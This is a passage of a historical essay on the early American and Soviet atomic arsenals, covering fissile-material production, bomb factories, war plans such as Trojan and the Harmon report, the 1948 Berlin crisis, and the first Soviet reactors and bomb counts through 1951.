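The stockpile doubled about four and a half times in three years. New plutonium accounts for 1.9 of those doublings, or 43 percent of the growth, stored plutonium for another 1.9, or 41 percent, and better design for 0.7, or 16 percent. Without the stored plutonium, which the country could use only once, new plutonium accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining growth and better design for about one-quarter.

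Design mattered more than these percentages may suggest. With the Nagasaki design, 1,130 kilograms would have been enough for only 182 bombs, so 117 of the 299 depended on the new cores. By the same reasoning, 221 depended on plutonium made after mid-1947. These add up to more than 299 because many bombs needed both.

The weakest assumption is that every kilogram was in a bomb. Sandstone used some plutonium, and workshops always have metal in process. If a tenth of the total was elsewhere, the average bomb contained 3.4 kilograms and the design factor rises from 1.6 to 1.8. The factor also falls to 1.4 if the estimate of Hanford's output is a fifth too low, and rises to 1.9 if it is a fifth too high. Better records may not fully settle Hanford's output, since the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) says that production before 1970 remains uncertain.

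The calculation also does not count uranium as an input. By 1950 the enrichment plants had made about 7 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, or 23 kilograms for every bomb in the stockpile. So part of the gain credited to design came from uranium that Oak Ridge had made before composite cores came into use.

### Factories and the rebuilding of old bombs

The Commission could not have turned this plutonium into bombs at such a rate under the arrangements of 1947. The Mark III was large and heavy, took a long time to assemble, and had a weak tail. Over the next few years the Commission converted an obsolete Oak Ridge plant to make weapon parts and moved the engineering of non-nuclear components from Los Alamos to Sandia, so that Los Alamos could concentrate on research. The Mark IV was the first bomb the Commission could mass-produce. In 1952 it opened parts factories at Rocky Flats, Colorado; Kansas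 City; and Burlington, Iowa, and an assembly plant at Amarillo, Texas.

The United States built 4 bombs in 1947, 123 in 1949 and 644 in 1952. It built 1,192 in the three years to 1952 and retired 521, so about 44 percent of the new bombs only replaced old ones. From 1947 to 1951 it retired 289 bombs, more than the whole stockpile of 1949, so few of the 1949 bombs can have remained in their original form.

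This replacement work applied the better designs to the plutonium in older bombs. If production had still been on a laboratory scale, the Commission would have had to choose between rebuilding its old bombs and adding new ones, but by 1950 it could do both.

The factories do not seem to have limited bomb production after that. Construction fell from 644 bombs in 1952 to 345 in 1953, although the plants could presumably have built more and the output of weapon-grade uranium rose by nearly three-quarters. Plutonium may have been scarce, since Hanford had gained no new reactor between October 1950 and November 1952. Or there may have been fewer old bombs left to replace. Retirements fell from 241 to 17, so the net addition to the stockpile fell only from 403 to 328.

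### When the new plants began to count

The Commission expanded production in several rounds. After the Berlin crisis of 1948, it decided to add a third enrichment building, K-29, at Oak Ridge, and approved it in March 1949. Two months later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the military needed far more bombs than the plants could produce, even with K-29. The Soviet test in August 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 led the Commission to move from adding to existing sites to building new ones.

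| Expansion | Decision | First output | First stockpile count it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, H and DR reactors | 1947 | October 1949, October 1950 | 1950, 1951 |
| Oak Ridge, K-29 building | March 1949 | total output quadrupled in 1952 | about 1952 |
| Oak Ridge, K-31 and K-33 buildings | after June 1950 | further rises by 1954 | 1952–54 |
| Hanford, C reactor | after June 1950 | November 1952 | 1953 |
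| Paducah, Kentucky | late 1950 | 1952, as feed for Oak Ridge | about 1953 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina, five reactors | late 1950 | December 1953 to March 1955 | 1954 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | by 1952 | September 1954; highly enriched uranium from 1956 | 1956 |
| Hanford, KW and KE reactors | by 1952 | January and April 1955 | 1956 |

For reactors, "first output" means start-up, and the last column allows about six months for the fuel to cool and the separation plant to extract the plutonium. The entries for Oak Ridge are less exact because the buildings passed uranium to one another and the Department of Energy reports their combined output.

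Decisions usually took at least two years to have an effect. The Commission ordered the H reactor in 1947, but it could not add plutonium to the stockpile until about the spring of 1950. Savannah River, built on a new site, took longer. According to the reference article *Savannah River Plant*, the government had considered a second plutonium site in 1947 and 1948 because Soviet bombers might reach Hanford, but rejected it because of the cost. In 1950 it wanted a second site partly to make tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that it expected to need in quantity for the hydrogen bomb.

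Construction ran only a few months late. At the end of May 1953 the Savannah River reactors were 60 percent complete, and the Commission expected the first to start production in September, but it started in December. The first of the two giant reactors at Hanford, due in October 1954, started in January 1955, and the second started on schedule.

The effect of the expansion is clearest in the output of weapon-grade uranium, which stayed between 1.1 and 1.7 tonnes a year from 1947 to 1951, then rose to 4.2 tonnes in 1952 and 17.4 tonnes in 1955. Output dipped in 1951, and the Department of Energy gives no reason. The expansion itself may have caused the dip. An enrichment plant holds a large amount of uranium in its pipes and equipment, which the department counts as production only when operators withdraw it. Filling and connecting new buildings could have temporarily reduced withdrawals.

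Paducah enriched uranium to at most 2 percent, too little for weapons, and sent it to Oak Ridge, and later Portsmouth, for further enrichment. A tonne of its product held up to 20 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 7 in a tonne of natural uranium, so those plants could produce more weapon-grade uranium with the same equipment.

The total weapon-grade uranium produced, divided by the number of weapons, fell from 75 kilograms per weapon in 1948 to 23 in 1950 and 15 in 1952, then rose to 21 in 1955. The totals include uranium in storage, tests and reactor fuel, so these figures are not the amounts inside each bomb. The fall suggests that bomb builders were drawing on a reserve of uranium until 1952. After that, uranium output grew faster than the stockpile, or the newer weapons used more uranium, as thermonuclear weapons generally do.

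From 1950 to 1955, cumulative production of weapon-grade uranium grew about sevenfold and the weapons stockpile about eightfold. In the late 1940s, by contrast, the stockpile had grown many times faster than the supply of weapon material. By the early 1950s, the United States had used up most of the easy gains from idle plutonium and uranium, so further growth in the stockpile required producing more material.

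The official production figures seem reliable enough for this comparison. Von Hippel checked them against data on enrichment work, reactor heat and uranium purchases that the government had published separately years earlier. He estimated that the United States had bought and used natural uranium containing about 1,495 tonnes of uranium-235, and that the declared production would have required about 1,469 tonnes. He thought the agreement was better than anyone should expect, given the uncertainties. But the check covers the total for the whole Cold War, so it would not reveal an error of a few tonnes in the early years.

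Savannah River contributed less plutonium to the 1955 stockpile than one might expect from its five reactors. Only the first two had started before the summer of 1954, and over the years the site used many of its neutrons to make tritium instead of plutonium. Hanford's KW and KE reactors, each designed for 1,800 megawatts, nearly tripled the site's capacity, but hardly any of their plutonium could have been in a bomb by the middle of 1955. Portsmouth produced no highly enriched uranium until 1956.

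The number of weapons grew most after these plants were running. Production of highly enriched uranium, at all levels of enrichment, rose from 34 tonnes in 1955 to 60 in 1956 and 102 in 1959. Hanford's engineers also kept raising the power of the old reactors, and by the early 1960s the B reactor, designed for 250 megawatts, was running at 2,210. Between 1952 and 1964 the government spent $24.3 billion on warheads and the plants that made them, about six times the cost of the wartime project, adjusted for inflation. In 1959 it built 7,088 weapons, nearly three times as many as it had owned in 1955.

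## What the small American arsenal could do in war and diplomacy, 1945–1950

For about four years after Hiroshima, the United States probably could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of western Europe with atomic bombs. It had few bombs, even fewer crews trained to drop them, and no quick way to get them to their targets. In 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that even an attack on 70 Soviet cities would not force a surrender. The bombs' effect on diplomacy is harder to judge, because very few people on either side knew how many there were, and even a small number may have been enough to deter the Soviet Union.

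### The request of September 1945

On 15 September 1945, less than two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent Groves a study of how many atomic bombs the country needed. Norstad's planners put the minimum at 123 and the ideal number at 466, while the stockpile at the end of that year was two.

The planners' calculation survives with the general's reply, Groves (1945), *Atomic Bomb Production*. They took the Soviet Union as the likely enemy and listed 66 cities that together made 95 percent of its aircraft and 97 percent of its tanks. To estimate the minimum number of bombs needed, they counted only the fifteen most important cities. They thought three well-placed bombs would put a modern city of any size out of action for some time, and five of the fifteen needed fewer than three, so the cities required 39 bombs. They added ten for air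 bases from which an enemy might reach the United States and ten to block routes such as the Dardanelles and the Suez Canal, for a total of 59.

The planners expected to lose 35 percent of the bombers in the first attacks, and they expected about three-quarters of the bombs dropped to land close enough to the target. Together, these estimates meant that just under half of the bombs would succeed, and the planners used 48 percent. To get 59 bombs on target, they therefore needed 123 in stock. For all 66 cities, with up to six bombs on the largest, they needed 224 on target and 466 in stock.

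Groves called the numbers excessive because he thought the planners had underestimated what one bomb could do, though he did not object to destroying Soviet cities. The planners had assumed that a bomb would destroy four square miles, and he thought the figure should be at least twice that. He also pointed out that a city stops working long before every building is destroyed. At one bomb per city, their method would have given a minimum of 73 bombs and an ideal of 179. The United States did not have 73 bombs until some time between mid-1948 and mid-1949.

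### War plans and the stockpile

Over the next four years, military planners wrote a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union. Nearly all of them began with Soviet armies overrunning most of Europe and American bombers striking back at Soviet cities from bases in Britain and elsewhere.

| Plan | Date | Atomic bombs | Cities or target areas | Bombs in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Forces request | September 1945 | 123 to 466 | 15 to 66 | 2 (end of 1945) |
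| First joint plan | January 1946 | 196 | 20 | 2 (end of 1945) |
| Pincher | spring 1946 | none stated | 30 | 9 (mid-1946) |
| Joint planners' study | July 1947 | 34 | 24 | 13 (mid-1947) |
| Trojan | January 1949 | 133 | 70 | 50 (mid-1948), 170 (mid-1949) |
| Offtackle | late 1949 | up to 292 | 123 | 170 (mid-1949), 299 (mid-1950) |

American war planners in 1946 did not know how many atomic bombs existed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), they assumed that a large number would be available at once, when the country had nine. That is the mid-1946 count, but the plan dates from January, when the number was probably closer to two. In July 1947, when there were thirteen bombs, another group of planners assumed that between 100 and 200 would be available and assigned 34 of them to Soviet cities, including seven to Moscow.

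Secrecy explains much of this, since officials seldom wrote down the number of bombs. When General Curtis LeMay, then the air forces' head of research, asked for it in April 1947, Groves replied, "I force myself to forget the numbers involved." James Forrestal admitted while secretary of the Navy that he did not know it either. This kept the number from the Soviet Union, but it also meant that the officers who would have had to fight the war were planning to use bombs that did not exist.

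In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved their first joint war plan, Halfmoon, under which the atomic attack would begin fifteen days after a Soviet invasion. Trojan, the updated version of January 1949, moved the first strike up to the ninth day, with 25 bombs, and included the first detailed list of targets. It called for 133 bombs in total, when the United States probably had about 110, assuming the stockpile grew steadily between the mid-1948 and mid-1949 counts. The gap between plans and bombs had therefore nearly closed by 1949. But Trojan would have used most of the stockpile within a month, and further attacks would have depended on how fast the factories made more bombs.

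The number of bombs planners requested is a poor measure of what the arsenal could do. Abrahamson gives an estimate of about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, while General George Kenney, who would have commanded the attack, wanted at least 200, all delivered at once. The military also kept asking for more as the supply grew. Norris reports that Army general James Gavin said in 1956 and 1957 that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. A stockpile smaller than requested may still be useful, so a better measure is how many bombs the Air Force could have delivered and what damage they would have done.

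### Aircraft, crews and accuracy

An ordinary B-29 bomber could not carry an atomic bomb until mechanics rebuilt the bomb bay, fitted new engines and propellers, and stripped out most of the armour and guns. The work cost $32,500 per aircraft and was not especially difficult, but it was secret, so mechanics waited up to six months for clearance. By March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had approved 124 applications and had more than 3,200 waiting. Because of secrecy, nobody had told the manufacturer of a newer aircraft, the B-45, how big the bomb was, and the aircraft could not hold it.

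The Air Forces had 15 B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs in August 1945, 23 at the end of 1946 and 32 in working order at the start of 1948. All 32 belonged to the 509th Bombardment Group in New Mexico. In January 1948 six crews were qualified for atomic missions, and enough trained people were available to form another 14 in an emergency. For much of this period, the country had fewer bombs than modified aircraft, and fewer qualified crews than bombs.

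The B-29 also lacked the range to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back, so it needed bases in Europe, the Middle East or Asia. Even from those bases, up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for a return flight.

Practice attacks went badly. In May 1947 the Air Forces' new Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for long-range bombing, ordered 101 B-29s to make a mock attack on New York, and 30 of them never took off. The command's crews usually practised at about 15,000 feet, half the height at which they expected to fight, and often aimed at reflectors that showed up clearly on radar. LeMay took over the command in October 1948, and the following January he sent his crews on a simulated night attack against an airfield near Dayton, Ohio, from 30,000 feet, with maps from 1938. Two-thirds of their 303 bomb runs missed by more than 7,000 feet, and the average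 error was 10,000 feet.

Reported accuracy then improved. In an April 1950 briefing for Air Force leaders, Strategic Air Command (1950) put the average error on a crew's first run at a target at about 2,500 feet, down from 5,000 in January 1949. The earlier figure is half the Dayton error of 10,000 feet, presumably because the average included easier targets. The officers estimated that a bomb would destroy its target from up to about 5,000 feet away. If bombs scatter around the aiming point in a bell-shaped pattern, fewer than one in five would land that close with an average error of 10,000 feet, and about nineteen in twenty would with an average error of 2,500 feet. Better aim alone could therefore have made each bomb about five times as likely to destroy its target, although the crews over Ohio faced no enemy fire.

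By then the command had 512 bombers, 256 of which could carry the atomic bomb. Under Offtackle, it planned to send seven bomb groups to Britain within five days and launch the first strike on the sixth, with 70 bombs for 32 targets. From Britain, 201 bombers would cross the Soviet border in two streams, north and south, and finish the attack about four hours later. Most would carry no atomic bomb. Each bomber that did would fly in a group of three to five aircraft, to give the defenders more aircraft to shoot at.

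The same officers listed what could go wrong. They had enough information to strike only 60 of Offtackle's 123 targets, and wanted aircraft to photograph the rest before bombers attacked. They had about one wing of reconnaissance aircraft and thought they needed four. Three of the British bases had runways that were too short. The largest bomber, the B-36, could not operate from Alaska when the temperature fell below minus 30, because it might not start again after landing. They considered the lack of long-range fighters one of the most serious problems, because for much of the year the bombers would fly part of the route in daylight without an escort.

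According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, other officers in the Navy, the Army and the Air Force itself questioned the broader assumption that air attack would bring down Soviet industry.

### The Harmon report

Forrestal, by then secretary of defense, asked in October 1948 what the planned attack would achieve. The Joint Chiefs gave the question to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee's May 1949 report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), is the best evidence of what informed officers thought the arsenal could do.

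The committee evaluated the opening phase of Trojan, in which bombers would attack 30 cities in the first two weeks and another 40 by the end of the first month. The officers had instructions to assume that every bomb reached its target, because a separate study was examining whether the bombers would get through. They also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, which was optimistic in May 1949, four months after the Dayton exercise. Censors later removed the 3,000-foot figure from one copy of Harmon and colleagues but left it in another.

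Even so, the officers did not expect the attack to win the war. They estimated that it would temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Fuel production would suffer the worst damage, and electric power would suffer little. The attack would probably wreck three-quarters of Soviet oil refining and all production of high-grade aviation fuel.

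The estimate of 30 to 40 percent involved a good deal of judgement. Information on individual factories was so poor that the committee instead estimated how much of the Soviet Union's urban area the bombs would damage and assumed that industry would suffer in proportion. This gave 20 to 30 percent. The higher final figure also accounted for casualties, shock and the effects of one industry's losses on another.

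The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself "bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the Soviet leadership's hold on the people. It expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight, because the bombing would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers. The attack also would not seriously hinder the Soviet army's first advances into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would slow only later, as it ran out of fuel and equipment, and the committee could not say when because it did not know how much the Soviet Union had stored. It also had the example of Germany, which had kept up and even raised its production of essential war materials under heavy bombing until 1944.

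The committee did work out what would happen if fewer bombs arrived:

| Share of Trojan's bombs delivered | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, millions | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Other casualties, millions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Urban area destroyed or heavily damaged, square miles | 80 | 160 | 240 | 320 |
| Share of all Soviet urban area | 3% | 6% | 9% | 12% |

The death toll in the last column is slightly higher than the 2.7 million in the conclusions, apparently because of rounding. If the 1945 planners were right that about half the bombs would be effective, the second column is the realistic one.

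Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet ability to make war. They described the advantages of using it early as "transcending" and recommended every reasonable effort to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. They argued that the bombs would help armies, navies and later air attacks to win a long war. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but in July 1949 they added that the conclusions about Soviet morale were informed opinion on a subject that nobody could assess firmly. That caveat seems fair because, although the committee had read widely and interviewed experts, no country had ever been through such an attack.

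### The case for a few bombs

Norstad's planners called the two atomic attacks on Japan "spectacularly successful", and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second. If two bombs could end a war, an arsenal of nine or thirteen might seem formidable.

But Japan in August 1945 was a special case. It had lost its navy, its air defences were weak, and American aircraft were based within easy range. The Soviet Union also declared war on it the day before the Nagasaki bomb, and historians still argue over how much that contributed to its surrender. In 1948 the Soviet Union had a huge army in central Europe, and its main cities were much farther apart and harder to reach than Japan's. Abrahamson doubts that a war against it could have ended after two bombs, as the war against Japan did.

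A better argument that the small arsenal mattered is that the Soviet government did not know how small it was. Stalin told his scientists that Hiroshima had "shaken the whole world" and destroyed the balance of power. Good intelligence might even have made the arsenal look bigger. A spy who knew how much plutonium Hanford had made and how much one bomb needed, but did not know about the shortage of parts, would have estimated that the United States had at least three times as many bombs as it did.

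Deterrence may also need very few bombs, because a government considering war has to weigh the loss of its capital, and a handful of bombs would be enough to destroy it. American leaders relied on this to some extent. Forrestal wrote that the country was taking "a calculated risk" by spending money on Europe's recovery instead of its own defences, and he named the atomic monopoly as one of the things that made the risk acceptable. Even unused, the bombs made it easier for the United States to demobilise.

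It is unclear whether the bombs deterred anyone. In April 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said he did not expect the Soviet Union to start a war within five years except through stupidity or blunder. If he was right, the bombs had little to deter. The planners wrote little about deterrence at first. By the time of Trojan, they warned that Soviet leaders must not have "the slightest doubt" that the United States would use the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

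When Truman heard about Halfmoon in May 1948, however, he asked for another plan that did not use atomic bombs, in case a treaty outlawed them or the American people would not allow their use. Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs in July to ignore the request. In September 1948 the government adopted a policy that the armed forces should be ready to use atomic weapons but only the president could decide to do so.

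### Berlin, 1948

The Berlin crisis began during this argument. The western powers occupied part of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Soviet Union had already cut the roads to the western sectors, and on 24 June 1948 it stopped all rail and barge traffic to them as well. Truman was determined to stay but thought it too risky to force a way through, because Soviet forces in the area vastly outnumbered western ones. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air instead.

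Truman also agreed to send bombers to Europe. Two squadrons of B-29s landed in England on 17 July, and two more groups followed within weeks. Carl Spaatz, the recently retired head of the Air Force, wrote in *Newsweek* that one group of B-29s with atomic bombs had the power of 79,200 fully loaded wartime B-17s.

The bombers in England had no atomic bombs, and none had the modifications needed to carry them. Their crews believed they were on a training exercise. LeMay, who then commanded the American air forces in Europe, later said the aircraft "weren't too much good". The Air Force had asked for custody of the atomic bombs, but Truman had refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The first unit that could deliver an atomic bomb did not reach Britain until July 1949, two months after the blockade ended.

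The 509th Bomb Group in New Mexico could have attacked, but slowly. Officers estimated that the first assembled bomb would take five days to reach the group, and they doubted that anyone could assemble 20 bombs in a month. As the crisis built in the spring, the only trained assembly team was in the Pacific for the Sandstone tests.

These figures give a rough idea of what the arsenal of about 50 bombs could have done that summer. If the assembly teams had managed 20 bombs in the first month, and there had been crews for all of them, the 48 percent success rate assumed in 1945 would have put about ten on target. The Harmon committee later estimated that Trojan's 133 bombs would kill up to 2.7 million people. At that rate, ten would have killed about 200,000. The number might have been higher, because planners would have sent the first bombs to the biggest cities. It might also have been lower,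 because the bombs of 1948 were less powerful than later ones and the crews' aim was probably much worse than the planners had assumed. Either way, the attack would have been terrible, but it could not have stopped the Soviet army in Germany.

The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, after ten months. The airlift deserves most of the credit. It had delivered more than two million tons of supplies, although the Joint Chiefs had concluded the previous July that it could not be kept up for long. If the bombers were meant to make Stalin reopen the roads, they did not do so quickly. He never shot at the transport aircraft, and the bombers may have helped to discourage him. But he may have wanted to avoid a war anyway, and it is uncertain how much he knew about what the B-29s could carry.

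A more visible practical result of the deployment was a permanent American air headquarters in Britain, in place from 1948 to receive American bombers. Until then, they had gone there only for short visits. When Strategic Air Command had a force capable of a real atomic attack in 1950, it planned to launch most of it from British airfields.

### Do bigger arsenals win crises?

Political scientists have tried to settle this kind of question by comparing many crises. Two studies in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* seem to reach opposite conclusions.

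Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied the 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. These involved 26 pairs of opposing states, and he counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 cases. His statistical analysis found that the state with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted, even after he allowed for conventional military strength. Kroenig argues that both sides in such a crisis risk nuclear war, and the side that would suffer less in that war can accept a greater risk, so its opponent tends to back down first.

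In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state demanded that another change its behaviour, for instance by giving up territory, and threatened force if it refused. Threats from states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing the thing in dispute, and that using them to punish a refusal would damage the attacker's reputation and foreign relations so badly that the threat is hard to believe.

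Both findings could be true, because the studies measure different things. Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other and counts any kind of success, including keeping what a state already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with all others and count only successful demands for change. They accept that nuclear weapons may be good for deterrence. In Berlin, the United States was mainly trying to keep its position, while the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, was trying to force a change. The Soviet failure therefore does not contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding.

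Neither study provides much evidence about an arsenal of a few dozen bombs. Kroenig's cases leave out the American monopoly because the Soviet Union had no bomb until August 1949. His main measure records only which side had more warheads, so a lead of 299 to a handful counts the same as a lead of 60 to 50. He also counts each pair twice, which makes the sample look larger than it is because one side's win is often the other's loss. Sechser and Fuhrmann's basic comparison does not distinguish a state with nine bombs from one with thousands, and only a few of their 200 threats can come from the four years of monopoly.

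Kroenig's explanation implies that the United States should have been more willing than the Soviet Union to take risks in 1948, because the Soviet Union could not have hit an American city with an atomic bomb. Yet Truman would not send an armed convoy up the road to Berlin. The Soviet army in Germany deterred him, and he did not have enough usable bombs to offset it.

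## Soviet Union, 1949–1955: from one test to a usable force

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using plutonium from its only production reactor. It had two more bombs by the end of 1949, 11 by the end of 1950 and about 35 by the end of 1951, when it had trained seven bomber crews to drop them. Unlike the United States in 1946 and 1947, it turned nearly all its plutonium into bombs within months, so its number of bombs closely followed its reactors' output. Preparing the stores, crews and aircraft took longer.

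### What was left on 29 August 1949

The reactor, A, stood at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed town in the Urals. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) reconstructs its output from Soviet documents and memoirs. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948, reached its design power of 100 megawatts twelve days later, and made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium by the end of the year. But the aluminium tubes corroded, the uranium slugs swelled, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. In January 1949 the operators shut the reactor down to replace all the tubes, and they restarted it on 26 March.

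That shutdown limited how much plutonium could be ready by August. Fuel spent about 100 days in the reactor and then 30 to 40 days cooling before workers could process it, so uranium loaded in late March would not have reached the separation plant until August. The metal workshop made the bomb's two plutonium hemispheres that month, according to Chernyshev (2025), a historian of the project at the Russian weapons laboratory. Nearly all the plutonium in the test device therefore probably came from the 16.5 kilograms made in 1948. Diakov estimates that about 13 percent of the plutonium in the fuel ended up in waste in the early 1950s. At that rate, about 14 of the 16.5 kilograms would have been usable. The test device, a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, needed about 6 kilograms.

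The remaining 8 kilograms were in theory enough for a second bomb, but there probably wasn't one. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, later recalled that Stalin had asked before the test whether the plutonium could make two weaker bombs, to keep one in reserve. Khariton told him it could not. The rest of the plutonium may still have been in the separation plant, or the plant may have lost more in its first months than it did later.

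After its first test, the Soviet Union built two more bombs by the end of December. Chernyshev writes that it then possessed 19 kilograms of plutonium. Diakov gives the same figure for the reactor's output during 1949, so one of them may have confused stock with output, although 19 kilograms would also be a plausible stock.

### The next reactors

The government ordered the reactors for the next bombs well before the test. On 25 September 1948, when reactor A had been running for three months and its separation plant had not yet opened, it decided to build three larger reactors, called AV reactors. Each was to make 200 to 250 grams of plutonium a day, at least twice as much as A made at first. The first AV reactor started 18 months after the decision, the second after 30 months and the third after four years. If the government had waited for a successful test before ordering them, and construction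 had taken as long, the first would have started in early 1951 instead of April 1950.

| Reactor | Start-up | Design power, megawatts | Plutonium in first full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Chelyabinsk-40 | June 1948 | 100 | 19 kg |
| AV-1, Chelyabinsk-40 | April 1950 | 300 | 100 kg |
| AV-2, Chelyabinsk-40 | April 1951 | 300 | 100 kg |
| OK-180, Chelyabinsk-40 | October 1951 | 100 | 25 kg |
| AV-3, Chelyabinsk-40 | September 1952 | 300 | 20 kg, plus tritium |
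| I-1, Tomsk-7 | November 1955 | 400 | 170 kg |

The engineers also got more plutonium out of reactor A. In April 1949 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, proposed running it at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter and 140 to 150 in summer, when the cooling water was warmer. He also wanted to leave the fuel in longer. This produces more of an unwanted isotope, plutonium-240, but the project's scientists had found that a bomb could contain more of it than they had thought and still work. The reactor made about 0.1 kilograms of plutonium from each tonne of uranium in its first months and about 0.17 in the early 1950s. Allowing for losses in separation, making the plutonium for a Nagasaki-type bomb then took about 42 tonnes of uranium instead of 71.

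Total annual plutonium output rose from 19 kilograms in 1949 to 69 in 1950, 211 in 1951 and 307 in 1952. (Diakov's table prints 207 for 1952, but the figures for individual reactors and the running total imply 307.) Output then stayed at about 300 kilograms a year for two years. AV-3 was also making tritium, and from 1954 the OK-180 reactor made no plutonium for weapons. The first reactor at Tomsk-7, a new site in Siberia, added only 10 kilograms by the end of 1955.

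The figures for 1948 and 1949 come from official papers of the time, including a March 1951 report to Stalin. Diakov estimated most of the later figures from the reactors' operating power, so they are less certain. Chernyshev puts American plutonium production by the end of 1949 at about 950 kilograms, 27 times the Soviet total of about 35 kilograms.

### Ore from Germany and Central Asia

The Soviet Union began with almost no uranium. By Chernyshev's figures, its mines produced 2 tonnes in 1944 and 7 tonnes in 1945, while reactor A alone needed 120 to 150 tonnes to start. Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes in eastern Germany in May 1945. Altogether they took 35 tonnes of uranium metal and 300 tonnes of compounds out of Germany, enough for 150 to 200 tonnes of metal. Kurchatov told Khariton that the first 100 tonnes had brought the reactor forward by several years.

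New mines then replaced captured stocks as the source of uranium. The reference article *Soviet atomic bomb project* names two important sources, the Wismut company in East Germany and the Taboshar mine in Tajikistan. Chernyshev calculates that about 73 percent of the natural uranium the Soviet Union had acquired by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia, so only about a quarter came from Central Asia and the rest of the country.

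The Soviet Union's total uranium supply up to that date was a quarter of the American total, but in 1949 alone it obtained 86 percent as much as the United States did. If that is right, by the time of the test it was getting uranium almost as fast as the United States, and a shortage of reactors limited its plutonium production more than a shortage of ore did. At 0.17 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of uranium, the 211 kilograms made in 1951 would have required about 1,240 tonnes of uranium.

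### Enrichment starts slowly

Kurchatov had chosen plutonium for the first bomb, and uranium enrichment lagged. The government decided in December 1945 to build an enrichment plant at Sverdlovsk-44, also in the Urals. The plant, D-1, forced uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter atoms crossed slightly faster. It began work in November 1949, after the test, but could enrich uranium only to 75 percent. The uranium then had to go to Sverdlovsk-45, where a plant used large magnets to enrich it to weapon grade.

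According to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011), D-1 at first produced 178 grams a day, or about 65 kilograms a year if it ran without a break. After repairs and new machines, it could make tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year without electromagnetic separation. Podvig dates this capability to the end of 1952 and Chernyshev to 1950.

The Soviet Union then built more enrichment plants. Podvig measures their size in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and his totals imply that a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium took about 210 units.

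| Plant | Start | Capacity, units a year | Weapon-grade uranium that capacity could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-1 | November 1949 | 10,000 | about 50 kg a year |
| D-3 | 1952 or 1953 | 50,000 | about 240 kg a year |
| D-4 | 1954 | 100,000 | about 475 kg a year |
| SU-3 | 1955 | 100,000 | about 475 kg a year |
| D-5 | in stages, 1955–57 | 650,000 | about 3,100 kg a year |

The first four plants together could have made about 1.2 tonnes a year by 1955, compared with 17.4 tonnes in the United States that year. The Soviet figure leaves out the first stages of D-5 and a plant at Tomsk-7, which opened in July 1953 but did not reach full capacity until 1961. Even if these doubled the Soviet total, the United States would still have made about seven times as much.

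Chernyshev says that enriched uranium allowed the Soviet Union to increase its arsenal "severalfold in those years", beginning with the 1951 test of the RDS-3, a bomb with a core of plutonium and uranium. That seems too strong for the first few years, because in 1951 and 1952 the enrichment plants were adding tens of kilograms of enriched uranium a year, while the reactors were adding hundreds of kilograms of plutonium. The claim is more plausible for 1954 and 1955, when uranium output was growing fast and plutonium output was nearly flat.

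### Five bombs, 29 or 35

Histories of the Soviet programme disagree about the number of early bombs. Some give five by March 1950, with serial production beginning only in December 1951. Others give 29 bombs of the first type by the end of 1951. Government papers resolve most of the conflict. They are reprinted in Zavalishin (2007), *Создание промышленности ядерных боеприпасов*, a history of the Soviet bomb factories by a former director of the first one.

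On 29 October 1949, two months after the test, Stalin signed a plan for 153 plutonium bombs by the end of 1954. The annual targets were 2, 7, 18, 30, 42 and 54. A report to the leadership in November 1951 recorded two bombs made in 1949, nine in 1950 and 18 so far in 1951, not counting three used in tests. These add up to 29, so that count is correct for November. The report forecast six more by the end of December, for a total of 35. A count of five bombs by March 1950 is also possible, since only three of that year's nine would need to have been ready by then.

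The December 1951 date is when a new factory delivered its first three bombs. Until then, the bombs came from two pilot plants at KB-11, the design bureau at Sarov, east of Moscow, that had built the test device. The head of the bureau, Pavel Zernov, had proposed a factory in October 1948 that would make 100 bombs a year. The committee in charge of the project, under Lavrenti Beria, reduced this to 20 a year and limited the cost to 60 million roubles. For secrecy, the builders knew the factory as a repair shop. Prisoners did most of the construction, which was due to finish in December 1950 but took about a year longer.

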